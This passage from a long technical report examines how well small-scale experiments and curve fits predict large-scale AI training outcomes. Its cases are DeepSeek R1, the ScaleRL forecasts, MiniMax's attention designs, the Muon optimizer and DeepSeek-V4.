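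The second method was Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo had used to explore possible moves. DeepSeek's version split an answer into parts and explored different ways to continue from each. A language model has far more possible continuations than a chess player has moves, so DeepSeek capped the number it explored, but the cap could leave the search stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also depended on a value model, which estimates how promising a partial answer is, and DeepSeek found it hard to train a good one.

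When the model was answering questions, process rewards helped to rank finished answers, and tree search could improve results with a value model trained in advance. Neither method worked well enough for training the model. Guo and colleagues caution that these failures don't prove that the methods can't produce good reasoning models. Their experience with RL on small models is a good reason for that caution.

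### How soon rivals followed o1

DeepSeek had published some of the groundwork before OpenAI released anything. GRPO comes from its paper on DeepSeekMath, an earlier mathematical model.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | DeepSeek publishes GRPO |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek lets users try R1-Lite-Preview |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V3 |
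| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 and its method |

DeepSeek first showed its reasoning work publicly about two months after o1-preview, and released the finished model, R1, about four months after it. Other companies were almost as quick. Qwen released QwQ-32B-Preview before the end of 2024, and *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* describes Kimi k1.5, another model trained to reason with RL, alongside R1.

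By contrast, Bob McGrew told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI really started developing the idea of reasoning in 2021. Rivals knew that it could work, but they also started with better base models. If RL needs a strong base model, OpenAI may have been waiting for one during part of the next three years. By late 2024, several companies already had one.

According to the DeepSeek-AI Team, the final training run for R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips and the one for R1 took another 80, less than twelve days in total. Including the preparation of example answers, this cost $294,000 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of the base model at about $6 million, roughly twenty times as much. The $294,000 doesn't include the experiments on smaller models, so it understates the cost of developing the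 method.

R1-Zero produced its own chains of thought from questions with checkable answers, so DeepSeek did not need o1's hidden ones. DeepSeek acknowledges that its pre-training text included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, but that text dates from no later than July 2024, before o1 was available.

Knowing that a competitor has succeeded also changes how a laboratory should interpret a failed experiment. Suppose a small test fails 70% of the time for methods that work at full size, and every time for methods that don't. A laboratory that gave a method a 20% chance of working should lower that to 15% after a failure, and would probably move on. If a competitor's release had already raised its estimate to 90%, the same failure would only lower it to 86%, and it would make sense to try a larger model. DeepSeek hasn't said whether its small runs failed before or after o1-preview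 was released, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's success helped persuade it to continue.

It is also unclear when DeepSeek first saw the method work, so R1's lead time can't be measured. Guo and colleagues write that they "conducted experiments on Qwen2-Math-7B" before the launch of o1. Taken literally, this means that DeepSeek had started the work by early September 2024, and perhaps had good results, without OpenAI's example. But they mention the date to show that the base model could not have learned from o1's output, so they may mean only that Qwen released the model before then. They also tested the trained model on the 2025 exam, so at least part of the work came later. If the literal reading is right, R1 was partly an independent discovery, and a rival starting from nothing would have needed longer than the four months between the releases of o1 and R1.

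## ScaleRL: forecasting reinforcement learning from shorter runs

OpenAI and DeepSeek both showed scores rising as RL continued, but neither published a forecast of how high the scores would go. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to make such a forecast in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour training run, and the second half followed the curve closely. The researchers, most of whom did the work at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total on Nvidia GB200 chips. They named their final training recipe ScaleRL.

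### The S-shaped curve

The formula is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- C is the compute spent on RL, in GPU-hours.
- R(C) is the pass rate on unseen problems at that point.
- R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the model would approach with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain from R₀ to A.
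- B sets how steep the curve is. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes 81 times as much compute if B is 1, but only 9 times as much if B is 2.

On a logarithmic compute axis, the ScaleRL curve rises slowly, speeds up and then levels off, whereas the loss formula for pre-training describes progress that slows from the start. Each fitted ScaleRL curve applies to one model and one set of training problems, so a laboratory that changes either has to fit the curve again.

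Two hypothetical recipes both start at 0.20 and have a B of 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.55 and gets halfway from its starting score to its ceiling at 2,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 0.65 but takes 8,000 GPU-hours to get halfway.

| GPU-hours | Recipe one | Recipe two |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.375 | 0.290 |
| 8,000 | 0.480 | 0.425 |
| 19,000 | 0.517 | 0.517 |
| 64,000 | 0.539 | 0.600 |

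A laboratory that compared the scores at 2,000 hours would pick recipe one, which is the better choice only if the laboratory plans to stop before 19,000 hours. Fitting the curve is meant to reveal this before the laboratory pays for the long run.

### How the researchers tested it

Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, which the team had first trained on examples of reasoning. The RL problems came from Polaris-53K, a collection of maths problems with checkable answers. The researchers set aside 1,000 of them to measure progress. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of these problems 16 times, and the average pass rate gave one point on the curve.

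The team tested individual design choices in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, or about two days on 80 chips. It combined the best choices into ScaleRL, then removed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The largest run used about as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek's final run for R1-Zero, but on newer chips.

For the main forecast, Khatri and colleagues left out the first 1,500 hours, when the pass rate is often erratic, and fitted the curve to the data up to 50,000 hours. The fit gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and the run levelled off near 65%. They did the same with Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, using the first 16,000 hours to forecast the pass rate up to 45,000.

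These forecasts covered the last and flattest part of each curve. According to the fitted values, the smaller model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours and would reach 98% by 100,000, which would raise its score by at most about three percentage points. A guess that the score would stay the same would have been close. Scout had made about 90% of its gain when the forecast began.

The forecasts also extrapolated compute only twofold in one case and almost threefold in the other, compared with 10,000-fold for GPT-4's loss.

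The estimated ceiling still depended heavily on the choice of formula. A power law, the usual choice for pre-training, put the ceiling at 100% when the researchers fitted it to the same 50,000 hours, and at 74% when they left out everything before 5,000 hours. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5% either way. The researchers had considered only ceilings between 45% and 80% when fitting the S-shaped curve, so it could not have given 100%, but 64.5% is well inside that range.

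### Raising the ceiling or getting there sooner

A design choice can raise the ceiling A, or it can change B and C_mid, which determine how quickly the model approaches the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues estimated from three repeated runs that differences in A of less than 0.02 could be noise.

One of the largest improvements in the early tests came from calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, which raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Precision mattered because some chips write answers while others update the model, and the two groups run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training rule uses the ratio between those probabilities, so small errors can distort the updates.

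The update rule also affected the ceiling. DAPO, a variant of the GRPO algorithm that DeepSeek used, stops learning from a token once its probability has moved past a limit. CISPO, a newer rule from MiniMax, caps the token's influence but keeps learning from it. CISPO had a much higher ceiling than DAPO. DAPO's ceiling rose and then fell as the researchers loosened its limit, so a badly chosen limit could make the method look permanently worse.

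Other choices mainly changed the speed. Three ways of scaling the rewards gave similar results. PipelineRL, which immediately sends each new version of the model to the chips that generate answers, wasted less time than the usual method of alternating between generating answers and training. Khatri and colleagues write in their abstract that choices of this kind don't materially raise the ceiling, but in an appendix they write that PipelineRL raises it.

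Longer answers, larger batches and a larger model all raised the ceiling, according to the curves fitted to the longer runs.

| Run | Hours to reach half the gain | B | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| Same model, longer answers | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| Same model, larger batches | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

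The first two rows show a real case like the hypothetical example. According to the fitted curves, the standard run had made about 70% of its gain after 4,000 hours, while the run with longer answers had made only 12%. A two-day test would have made the standard recipe look better, even though its ceiling was lower.

Whether a choice affects the ceiling can also depend on the rest of the recipe. CISPO and higher precision had both mattered a lot in the earlier tests, but when the researchers removed features from ScaleRL one at a time, every version had about the same ceiling, even without one of these two. Higher precision did help on the larger Scout model, so a laboratory that dropped it after testing the 8-billion-parameter model would have missed that benefit.

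### When the ceiling is still open

A run that ends well before C_mid contains little information about A. In that region the formula is approximately

R ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀) × (C / C_mid)^B

In a short run, a recipe with a high ceiling and a late midpoint can score almost the same as one with a lower ceiling and an earlier midpoint. Suppose a variant of recipe two has a ceiling of 0.80 and a midpoint of 10,667 hours. At 2,000 hours, it scores 0.295 and the original scores 0.290. With 16,000 attempts per measurement, chance alone can move a score by about 0.004, so the laboratory could hardly tell the two recipes apart. At 64,000 hours, the variant scores 0.71 and the original scores 0.60.

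Near its midpoint, the curve looks like a straight line when compute is on a logarithmic axis. Recipe two scores 0.35 at 4,000 hours, 0.425 at 8,000 and 0.50 at 16,000, a gain of 0.075 for each doubling. A laboratory that extended the line would predict 0.575 at 32,000 hours, close to the true 0.56. At 256,000 hours it would predict 0.80, but the recipe would score 0.64. OpenAI's plots of o1 could show the middle of such a curve. If so, they don't show how much improvement remained.

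In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) chose a straight line because most of their RL runs ended before the scores levelled off. They argue that a ceiling can't be identified reliably without runs long enough to reach it.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two formulas in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with RL twice, once on maths problems and once on a mixture of maths and code. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps, where the two were often almost indistinguishable, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The maths run stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run levelled off, and the S-shaped curve predicted its average score better. Because each formula did better on one run, a laboratory couldn't have known in advance which forecast to trust.

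This weakens the case for using the S-shaped curve to choose between untested methods. Khatri and colleagues extended runs of recipes they had already found to be stable, and most of the gain had happened before the forecast began. Someone with a new method doesn't know where the curve's midpoint is, and may need a long run to find it.

### Forecasting a larger model

Khatri and colleagues fitted each model's curve to its own run, so their method can't replace a ladder of small models. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tried to predict across sizes. They trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 maths problems. Their formula describes the error rate L, which is one minus the pass rate:

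log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

N is the number of parameters, E(N) sets the starting level, and k(N) is the learning efficiency. If k is 0.1, for example, ten times the compute reduces the error rate by about a fifth. Tan and colleagues found that k grows with size but approaches a limit:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

K_max is that limit, and N₀ is the size at which a model reaches half of it. The researchers used models of up to 32 billion parameters to predict the learning efficiency of the 72-billion-parameter model, and the prediction closely matched the actual run. The formula also fitted Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

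Tan and colleagues' result is better evidence than anything in the ScaleRL study that small models can guide RL on large ones, though the target model was little more than twice the size of the largest model in the fit. Their formula is also a power law with the ceiling fixed at 100%, so it assumes that the error rate eventually falls to zero. Khatri and colleagues got the same ceiling when they fitted a power law to their long run, and later training contradicted it. Tan and colleagues' formula may describe the range they tested well but still be too optimistic about much longer runs.

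Shen and colleagues studied how pre-training affects later RL. They used chess because it let them do many complete runs. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, showed them examples of reasoning, and used RL to teach them to solve chess puzzles. A lower pre-training loss predicted a higher score after RL, and the rank correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.99 as RL compute increased. Models pre-trained on more games also improved faster during RL.

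Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter language model, starting RL from checkpoints that had seen between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. This suggests that the effect of a weak base model, which helped mislead DeepSeek in its early tests, can be partly predicted. But they left the hardest chess puzzles out of their overall scores because the models rarely solved them, so their formula doesn't predict when a model will first succeed on such problems.

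A larger model may also need different settings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which studies RL outside language modelling, finds that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in compute. If language models behave similarly, a laboratory that copies settings from a small RL run could underestimate how well a method works at full size, as happened with optimizers in pre-training.

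### Similar problems and wider ability

The main ScaleRL forecast was for the pass rate on maths problems reserved from the same collection as the training problems. Khatri and colleagues chose this measure because it gives a clean trend, and they say they did not fully study how well the gains generalise. ScaleRL's score on the 2024 AIME exam also rose with compute. But with smaller batches, scores on outside tests stopped improving early while the pass rate on the reserved problems continued to rise, so a laboratory that watched only the fitted curve would have missed the plateau.

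The forecasts had some success with a second subject. In a run that trained on maths and code together, the pass rate in each subject followed its own S-shaped curve, and the results of longer training stayed close to the forecasts. The run did not test forecasts for a subject left out of training.

Results are less encouraging for subjects the models weren't trained on. Tan and colleagues trained models on maths and found that they improved on other maths tests, from school problems to AIME, but only marginally in code and science. The larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues found that forecasts were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for maths. When they trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same maths problems, the Qwen and Gemma scores moved in opposite directions on many other tests. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a side effect it sees in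 one model will appear in another.

A forecast of how often a model will solve a problem on the first try does not show whether RL will also increase the share of problems it can solve given many tries. Cheng and colleagues found that, for maths problems, RL often raised the first-try rate but lowered the share solved at least once in 1,024 tries. On BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, RL raised the first-try rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved within 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%.

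Forecasts for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, may need more than one measure of training data. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts tasks, environments and recorded attempts separately, and finds that predicting the best way to divide a data budget requires these separate counts.

### Runs that fail

An S-shaped curve can't predict that a run will collapse, because it can only rise towards its ceiling. Khatri and colleagues' initial recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and their version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe after 6,000. Before a run became unstable, the length limit was often cutting off too many of the model's answers. When it cut off 10% to 15% of them, training usually deteriorated and did not recover without intervention. In ScaleRL's standard runs, the share stayed below 5% for most of training. A laboratory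 testing a new recipe may get better warning of a collapse from this percentage than from the pass rate.

Other researchers have had similar experiences. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) fits S-shaped curves to most of its RL runs but uses the best observed score as the ceiling when a run is too unstable to fit. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports a more stable result for a model that generates its own practice problems. Leaving out the last 30% of the run lowered the estimated ceiling by only 1.6%. But the paper measured the cumulative solve rate, which can't go down, so its curve was smoother than a curve of ordinary test scores would be.

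Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*. They collected 150 RL runs from more than twenty public sources and used forecasting methods to predict each run from its first 20%. They scored each method by how much it reduced error compared with repeating the last observed value. The best curve-fitting method in their main comparison reduced error by only 13% on RL reward curves, compared with 62% on the smoother loss curves from pre-training and fine-tuning.

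The test was harder than Khatri and colleagues' because the forecasters saw a fifth of each run instead of half, and many of the logs contained noisy rewards rather than an average over 16,000 attempts. Better measurement might recover some of the lost accuracy. But the runs were also more typical of what researchers get before they have selected a stable recipe.

Zhao and colleagues found that language models forecast runs better than curve fitting did when given each run's settings, description and code as well as its early scores. The best model reduced the error on reward curves by 43%, and about a third of its advantage came from reading the description and code. None of the methods could reliably identify in advance which runs would fail.

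## Linear attention, Muon and DeepSeek-V4: methods retested at larger scale

Predicting how a new method will behave in a much larger model is harder than forecasting the rest of a training run, as the ScaleRL study did. The Chinese company MiniMax tried a form of attention that needs less compute than standard attention. It matched the standard kind in small models but showed weaknesses in larger ones, and MiniMax went back to standard attention. Muon, an optimizer that became known through contests on small models, has since been used to train some of the largest open models, although researchers disagree about how much compute it saves. DeepSeek published several techniques in the months before it released V4 and used most of them in that model.

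### Full and linear attention

Attention is the part of a transformer that lets each token use information from earlier ones. The model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the current token's query with the key of each token so far, including its own, and takes a weighted average of their values:

output = Σ wᵢ vᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

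Here d is the number of entries in the query vector. Tokens whose keys are more similar to the query get more weight. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much computation.

Linear attention leaves out the exponential. The model can then add each token's key and value to a running summary of fixed size, and apply the query to that summary instead of going back through the text. Doubling the text's length therefore only doubles the work, but a fixed-size summary can't preserve every detail of a long text.

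MiniMax's first large models of 2025, MiniMax-Text-01 and the reasoning model M1, alternated layers of full attention with layers of Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention. *MiniMax-M1* reports that each model has 456 billion parameters, with 45.9 billion active for each token. M1 could process a million tokens at once, eight times as many as DeepSeek-R1.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

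MiniMax used full attention in every layer of its next model, M2. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, explained the decision in October 2025 in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* According to Sun, the company's small hybrid models had done as well as full attention on the standard tests of the time, including MMLU and MATH, but the larger hybrid had "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks", which require a model to combine several pieces of information.

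Sun didn't say how large the deficits were or at what size they appeared. One possible explanation is that errors compound. Suppose a question takes eight steps, and a large model gets each step right 99% of the time with full attention and 97% with the hybrid. A test of single steps would show a difference of two percentage points, which is easy to miss, but the scores on whole questions would be 92% and 78%. A small model that got 60% of steps right with full attention and 59% with the hybrid would solve fewer than 2% of the eight-step questions either way, so testing it on them couldn't reveal the weakness.

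MiniMax wrote new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. Sun still had doubts, because the company hadn't checked whether those tests would predict real performance at a larger scale. He also warned that a change in the training data could reverse the result of an experiment from the month before. Linear attention was also more sensitive to numerical precision, and the software for running it was less mature.

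The company also tried sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a limited stretch of recent text. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports experiments at M2's full size, 230 billion parameters with 9.8 billion active. MiniMax took models trained with full attention, changed some of the attention to sliding windows, and continued pre-training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens.

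| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating with a language guide in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |

These models were all the same size, so size can't explain why the problem appeared in only some rows. A laboratory that ran only the first three tests would have approved the hybrid even after testing it at full scale.

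Raschka points out in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that the comparison after further training was mixed. MiniMax's hybrid scored lower on the programming test SWE-bench Verified (50.2 against 54.7) but higher on a simulated retail customer-service test (67.5 against 62.3). VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* nevertheless calls the evidence against MiniMax's lower-compute designs "definitive".

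MiniMax also didn't train these hybrids from scratch. Sun thinks a model learns many of its ways of finding distant information early in pre-training, and that later training can hardly change them. A model that used sliding windows from the start might learn different ones. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss uses sliding windows, which surprised Sun's team.

### Sparse attention in M3

MiniMax's next generation, M3, uses sparse attention, which keeps the exponential formula but applies it to only part of the text. A small scoring network divides the text so far into blocks of 128 tokens and selects the 16 it scores as most relevant, always including the current one. The model then applies ordinary attention to those blocks, which total at most 2,048 tokens. Unlike a sliding window, this method can reach any part of the text if the scoring network selects it. MiniMax trains the network to match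 the weights that the main attention gives to the selected tokens.

Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, give formulas for the number of operations under each design. With their test model's settings, full attention takes more operations than sparse attention by a factor of

32 / (1 + 131,072 / N)

where N is the length of the text in tokens. The factor is 0.97 at 4,096 tokens, 6.4 at 32,768, 16 at 131,072 and 28.4 at about a million. A test on short texts would therefore find no saving at all. The factor can't exceed 32, because the scoring network still has to look at every earlier token. At a million tokens, the actual speed-up was 14.2-fold for reading a prompt and 7.6-fold for writing an answer, because selecting and collecting the blocks also takes time.

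The researchers tested the method on a model with 109 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, trained on 3 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, each full run took about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 6% of M2's pre-training compute. They trained one model with full attention, one with sparse attention from nearly the beginning, and a third with full attention for 2.6 trillion tokens before converting it to sparse attention.

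Throughout the run, the first two models had almost identical losses. The sparse model scored 67.2 on MMLU, compared with 67.0 for the full-attention model, and did slightly worse on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks (66.6 against 67.7). After extra training on long texts, the converted model scored 72.1 on the same family of 128,000-token tests that had revealed the weakness of the sliding-window hybrid, and the full-attention model scored 72.0. On the part that involves following a chain of variables, a simple multi-hop task, the converted model scored 96.8 and the full-attention model scored 97.8.

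This test is much better than the one that misled MiniMax the first time, because it used a larger model and included long texts. But the quality comparisons stop at 128,000 tokens, while MiniMax advertises M3's efficiency at a million. Lai and colleagues say a gap remains in retrieving information from long texts. M3 also has around 428 billion parameters, according to MiniMax, which is about four times as many as the test model. MiniMax would have to train M3 again with full attention to confirm that the match holds at that size. It had released the model by June 2026, about eight months after Sun defended the return to full attention.

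### How Muon works

Most of a language model's parameters belong to matrices, or grids of numbers. For each matrix, training produces another matrix of the same shape, the gradient, which shows how changing each number would affect the loss. AdamW scales the adjustment to each number separately. Muon treats the matrix as a whole. It combines recent gradients into a matrix M, which has the form

M = U Σ Vᵀ

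U and V describe a set of directions, and Σ contains the strength of M in each one. Muon sets all these strengths to about 1, so the update is roughly UVᵀ. If the strengths are 10, 1 and 0.1, an update proportional to M would hardly change the model in the third direction, while Muon changes it about equally in all three.

Finding U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon pushes every strength towards 1 by applying a formula to M several times. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on that model, the last two steps turn a strength s into 2s − 1.5s³ + 0.5s⁵, which changes 0.9 to 1.002 and leaves 1 unchanged.

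Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024. It became known through public contests to train a small model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The contests partly guard against weak baselines, since anyone can enter a better-tuned version of the old method, but they can't show whether a method works on large models.

### Moonlight and the disputed saving

In February 2025, Moonshot AI used Muon at a larger scale to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 5.7 trillion tokens. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot adapted Muon for larger models by adding weight decay and adjusting the size of the update for each matrix.

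The second change was needed because the typical entry of UVᵀ gets smaller as the matrix grows, from about 0.031 for a square matrix with 1,024 rows to 0.016 for one with 4,096. Moonshot cancelled this effect by multiplying the update by the square root of the matrix's longer side. It then scaled the update to match a typical AdamW update, so it could use AdamW's learning rate for Muon.

Moonshot reported that Muon was about twice as compute-efficient as AdamW. That is well above the shrinking advantage measured by Wen and colleagues, who attribute many such claims to a weak baseline. Using AdamW's settings for Muon can bias the comparison in either direction. It may understate Muon's benefit if the settings are the best ones for AdamW, and it overstates the benefit if they are poor for AdamW but happen to suit Muon. Tuning the two optimizers separately avoids both problems.

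DeepSeek's settings for V4 are consistent with the rule that Qiu and colleagues recommend for Muon. DeepSeek uses the same scaling as Moonshot, so the effective step for a square matrix is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the width. Under the rule, this product should stay constant. It is 0.0173 for the smaller V4 model, which has a width of 4,096 and a peak learning rate of 0.00027, and 0.0169 for the larger one, which has a width of 7,168 and a peak learning rate of 0.00020. DeepSeek doesn't cite the rule as its reason and may have found the values by experiment.

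*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested Muon on two mixture-of-experts models far larger than those of Wen and colleagues. One had 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active, and the other had 72 billion, with 8 billion active. Each run used about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Muon matched or beat AdamW on tests of ability in both models, whereas Wen and colleagues' fitted curve had predicted a slight disadvantage at 7 billion parameters. But the two models differed in design from Wen and colleagues' models, and test scores don't directly give a compute multiplier.

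The advantage also grew with the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. Muon kept improving with larger batches while AdamW did not, a benefit that a contest on a small model with small batches would not reveal. A laboratory with many chips needs large batches to keep them busy, so it can benefit even if the saving at ordinary batch sizes is small. DeepSeek used batches of up to 75.5 million tokens for the smaller V4 model and 94.4 million for the larger, in the same range as the 50 million and 75 million in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*.

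*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) argues from a simplified mathematical model that Muon's loss falls with a steeper exponent than that of simpler optimizers. If so, its advantage should grow with scale. Let b be the old method's exponent and b′ the new one's, with the same floor. The compute multiplier is then proportional to

C^(b′/b − 1)

With b = 0.10 and b′ = 0.105, the advantage rises by 12% for each tenfold increase in compute. The theory covers an idealised memory task, and the experiments with language models test it only partially. Wen and colleagues measured the opposite trend in ordinary pre-training, so it is still unclear how the advantage scales.

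A method that needs less training text may still save no time if each step takes longer. *Dion* (2025) discusses how much computation Muon adds for a model the size of Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters. An earlier estimate put the extra computation at 0.5%, but it assumed that no chip would repeat another's work. Moonshot's implementation repeated work when it split a model across many chips. DeepSeek reduced the repetition in V4 by giving each chip a few complete matrices to update. A small test that counts only tokens or steps would not measure this extra computation.

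### Growing attention scores in Kimi K2

Moonshot ran into a different problem when it scaled Muon up for Kimi K2, its trillion-parameter model of July 2025. In a medium-sized trial run, the attention scores, the numbers q·k / √d inside the exponential, grew very large. A token whose score is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times as much weight. Very large scores can leave attention stuck on a single token and make training unstable.

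Moonshot controlled this with QK-Clip. After each update, QK-Clip finds the highest score in each attention head (one of several sets of queries and keys in a layer). If that score exceeds a limit, QK-Clip shrinks the matrices that produce the queries and keys. For example, if the limit is 100 and the highest score is 400, multiplying both matrices by √(100 / 400) = 0.5 brings the score back to 100.

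DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon but without QK-Clip, because the model's design allowed DeepSeek to rescale the queries and keys to a standard size before comparing them. Each query and key contains 512 numbers, so an attention score can't exceed √512, or about 23, before any learned scaling. The growing scores therefore came from combining Muon with a particular form of attention, and a test of Muon in a different architecture might not have shown them.

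### The techniques in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek (2026) released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. The larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and trained on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and trained on 32 trillion. DeepSeek had already published three of the techniques it was developing, and V4 uses two of them.

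| Technique | First published | Largest earlier model | First DeepSeek release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | September 2025 | 671 billion parameters | V3.2-Exp, September 2025 |
| Constrained hyper-connections (mHC) | December 2025 | 27 billion | V4 preview, April 2026 |
| Engram memory | January 2026 | 27 billion | V4.1-Flash, September 2026 |
| Muon | 2024, by Jordan and colleagues | about 1 trillion (Kimi K2) | V4 preview, April 2026 |

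DeepSeek tested its sparse attention in a public model, V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, about seven months before V4. V3.2-Exp has the same basic design and size as V3. A small network called the lightning indexer scores each earlier token, and the model attends only to those with the highest scores.

V4 combines this selection with compression. In some layers, it condenses every four tokens into one entry, then uses the indexer to select entries. For a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro selects 1,024 of about 250,000. In other layers, it condenses every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries, roughly 7,800 for the same text. A sliding window keeps the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. At this length, V4-Pro needs only 27% as much computation per token as V3.2, even though it has more active parameters. The successful test of V3.2-Exp gave DeepSeek evidence about the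 selection step, but not about selecting from compressed text.

Constrained hyper-connections change how information passes between layers. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its result to a single stream of numbers that runs through the model. Hyper-connections widen this to several parallel streams, four in V4, and let the model learn how to mix them:

X′ = B X + C F(A X)

X contains the streams and F is the layer. A combines the streams into the layer's input, C distributes the layer's output among them, and B mixes the existing streams. The original version of this idea improved performance, but *mHC* (2025) explains that it was unstable because nothing stopped the mixing from amplifying the signal at every layer.

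If each layer amplified the signal by 10%, the signal would be three times as strong after 12 layers, which a small model might tolerate. After V4-Pro's 61 layers, it would be over 300 times as strong. DeepSeek prevents this by requiring that the entries of B are never negative and that every row and column adds up to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing can't amplify the signal however many layers there are. DeepSeek enforces these constraints by repeatedly dividing each row and column by its total.

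The rule holds at any depth, which gave a reason beyond the test results to expect it to work in a much larger model. V4-Pro had nearly 60 times as many parameters as the largest model in the earlier tests. It came out about four months after the mHC paper, which left little time to train and prepare a model of that size, so DeepSeek may have committed to mHC before publishing the paper.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduced Engram, which stores information about short sequences of tokens in a large table. When the model reads "Leaning Tower of", for example, it can look up a stored list of numbers for that phrase instead of using several layers to work out what it refers to. The model learns how much to use the retrieved information in each context. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions this kind of memory only as a future direction. V4.1-Flash, released on 10 September 2026, brought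 Engram to a released model about eight months after its paper. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists it in the architecture alongside a revised version of mHC.

The time from paper to release doesn't measure lead time, because the papers appeared after the experiments. The techniques also often had to wait for the next suitable model. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* notes that V4 was DeepSeek's first new architecture since V3 in December 2024. Qu's *China’s DeepSeek Launches Long-Awaited AI Model* reports repeated delays to a major new model. A technique ready in mid-2025 would have had to wait for that model.

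### What V4 showed about the techniques

DeepSeek still met new problems at full scale. V4's loss repeatedly jumped during training, and going back to an earlier checkpoint didn't prevent more jumps. The researchers traced the jumps to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, which the system for assigning tokens to experts seemed to make worse. They found that it helped to limit the values directly and to assign tokens using a slightly older copy of the model's parameters. The second remedy slowed training by about 20% while it was active, so they switched it on only after a jump. They say they don't fully understand why either remedy works.

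To reduce risk, the company also "retained many preliminarily validated components and tricks" for the large run, which it says made the architecture relatively complex. Small tests had given it reasons to add each part, but to find out which parts were still useful alongside the others, it would have had to remove them one at a time from the finished combination.

V4's results are evidence that the techniques can work together at this size, but they don't show how much each contributes. V4-Flash's base model beat V3.2's on most tests with about a third as many active parameters, though it did worse on MATH (57.4 against 60.5) and on the programming test BigCodeBench (56.8 against 63.9). DeepSeek changed the attention, the connections between layers, the optimizer and the training data at once. It published no comparison with a V4-sized model that lacked mHC or used AdamW, so outsiders can't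 calculate a compute multiplier for either technique at full scale.

### How much past progress depended on scale

If many methods help more in larger models, small tests will undervalue them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues, suggests that this has happened with the most important method. Earlier work estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations of that period on small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain. When they added estimates for other innovations, based on published work, the total was still less than a hundredfold.

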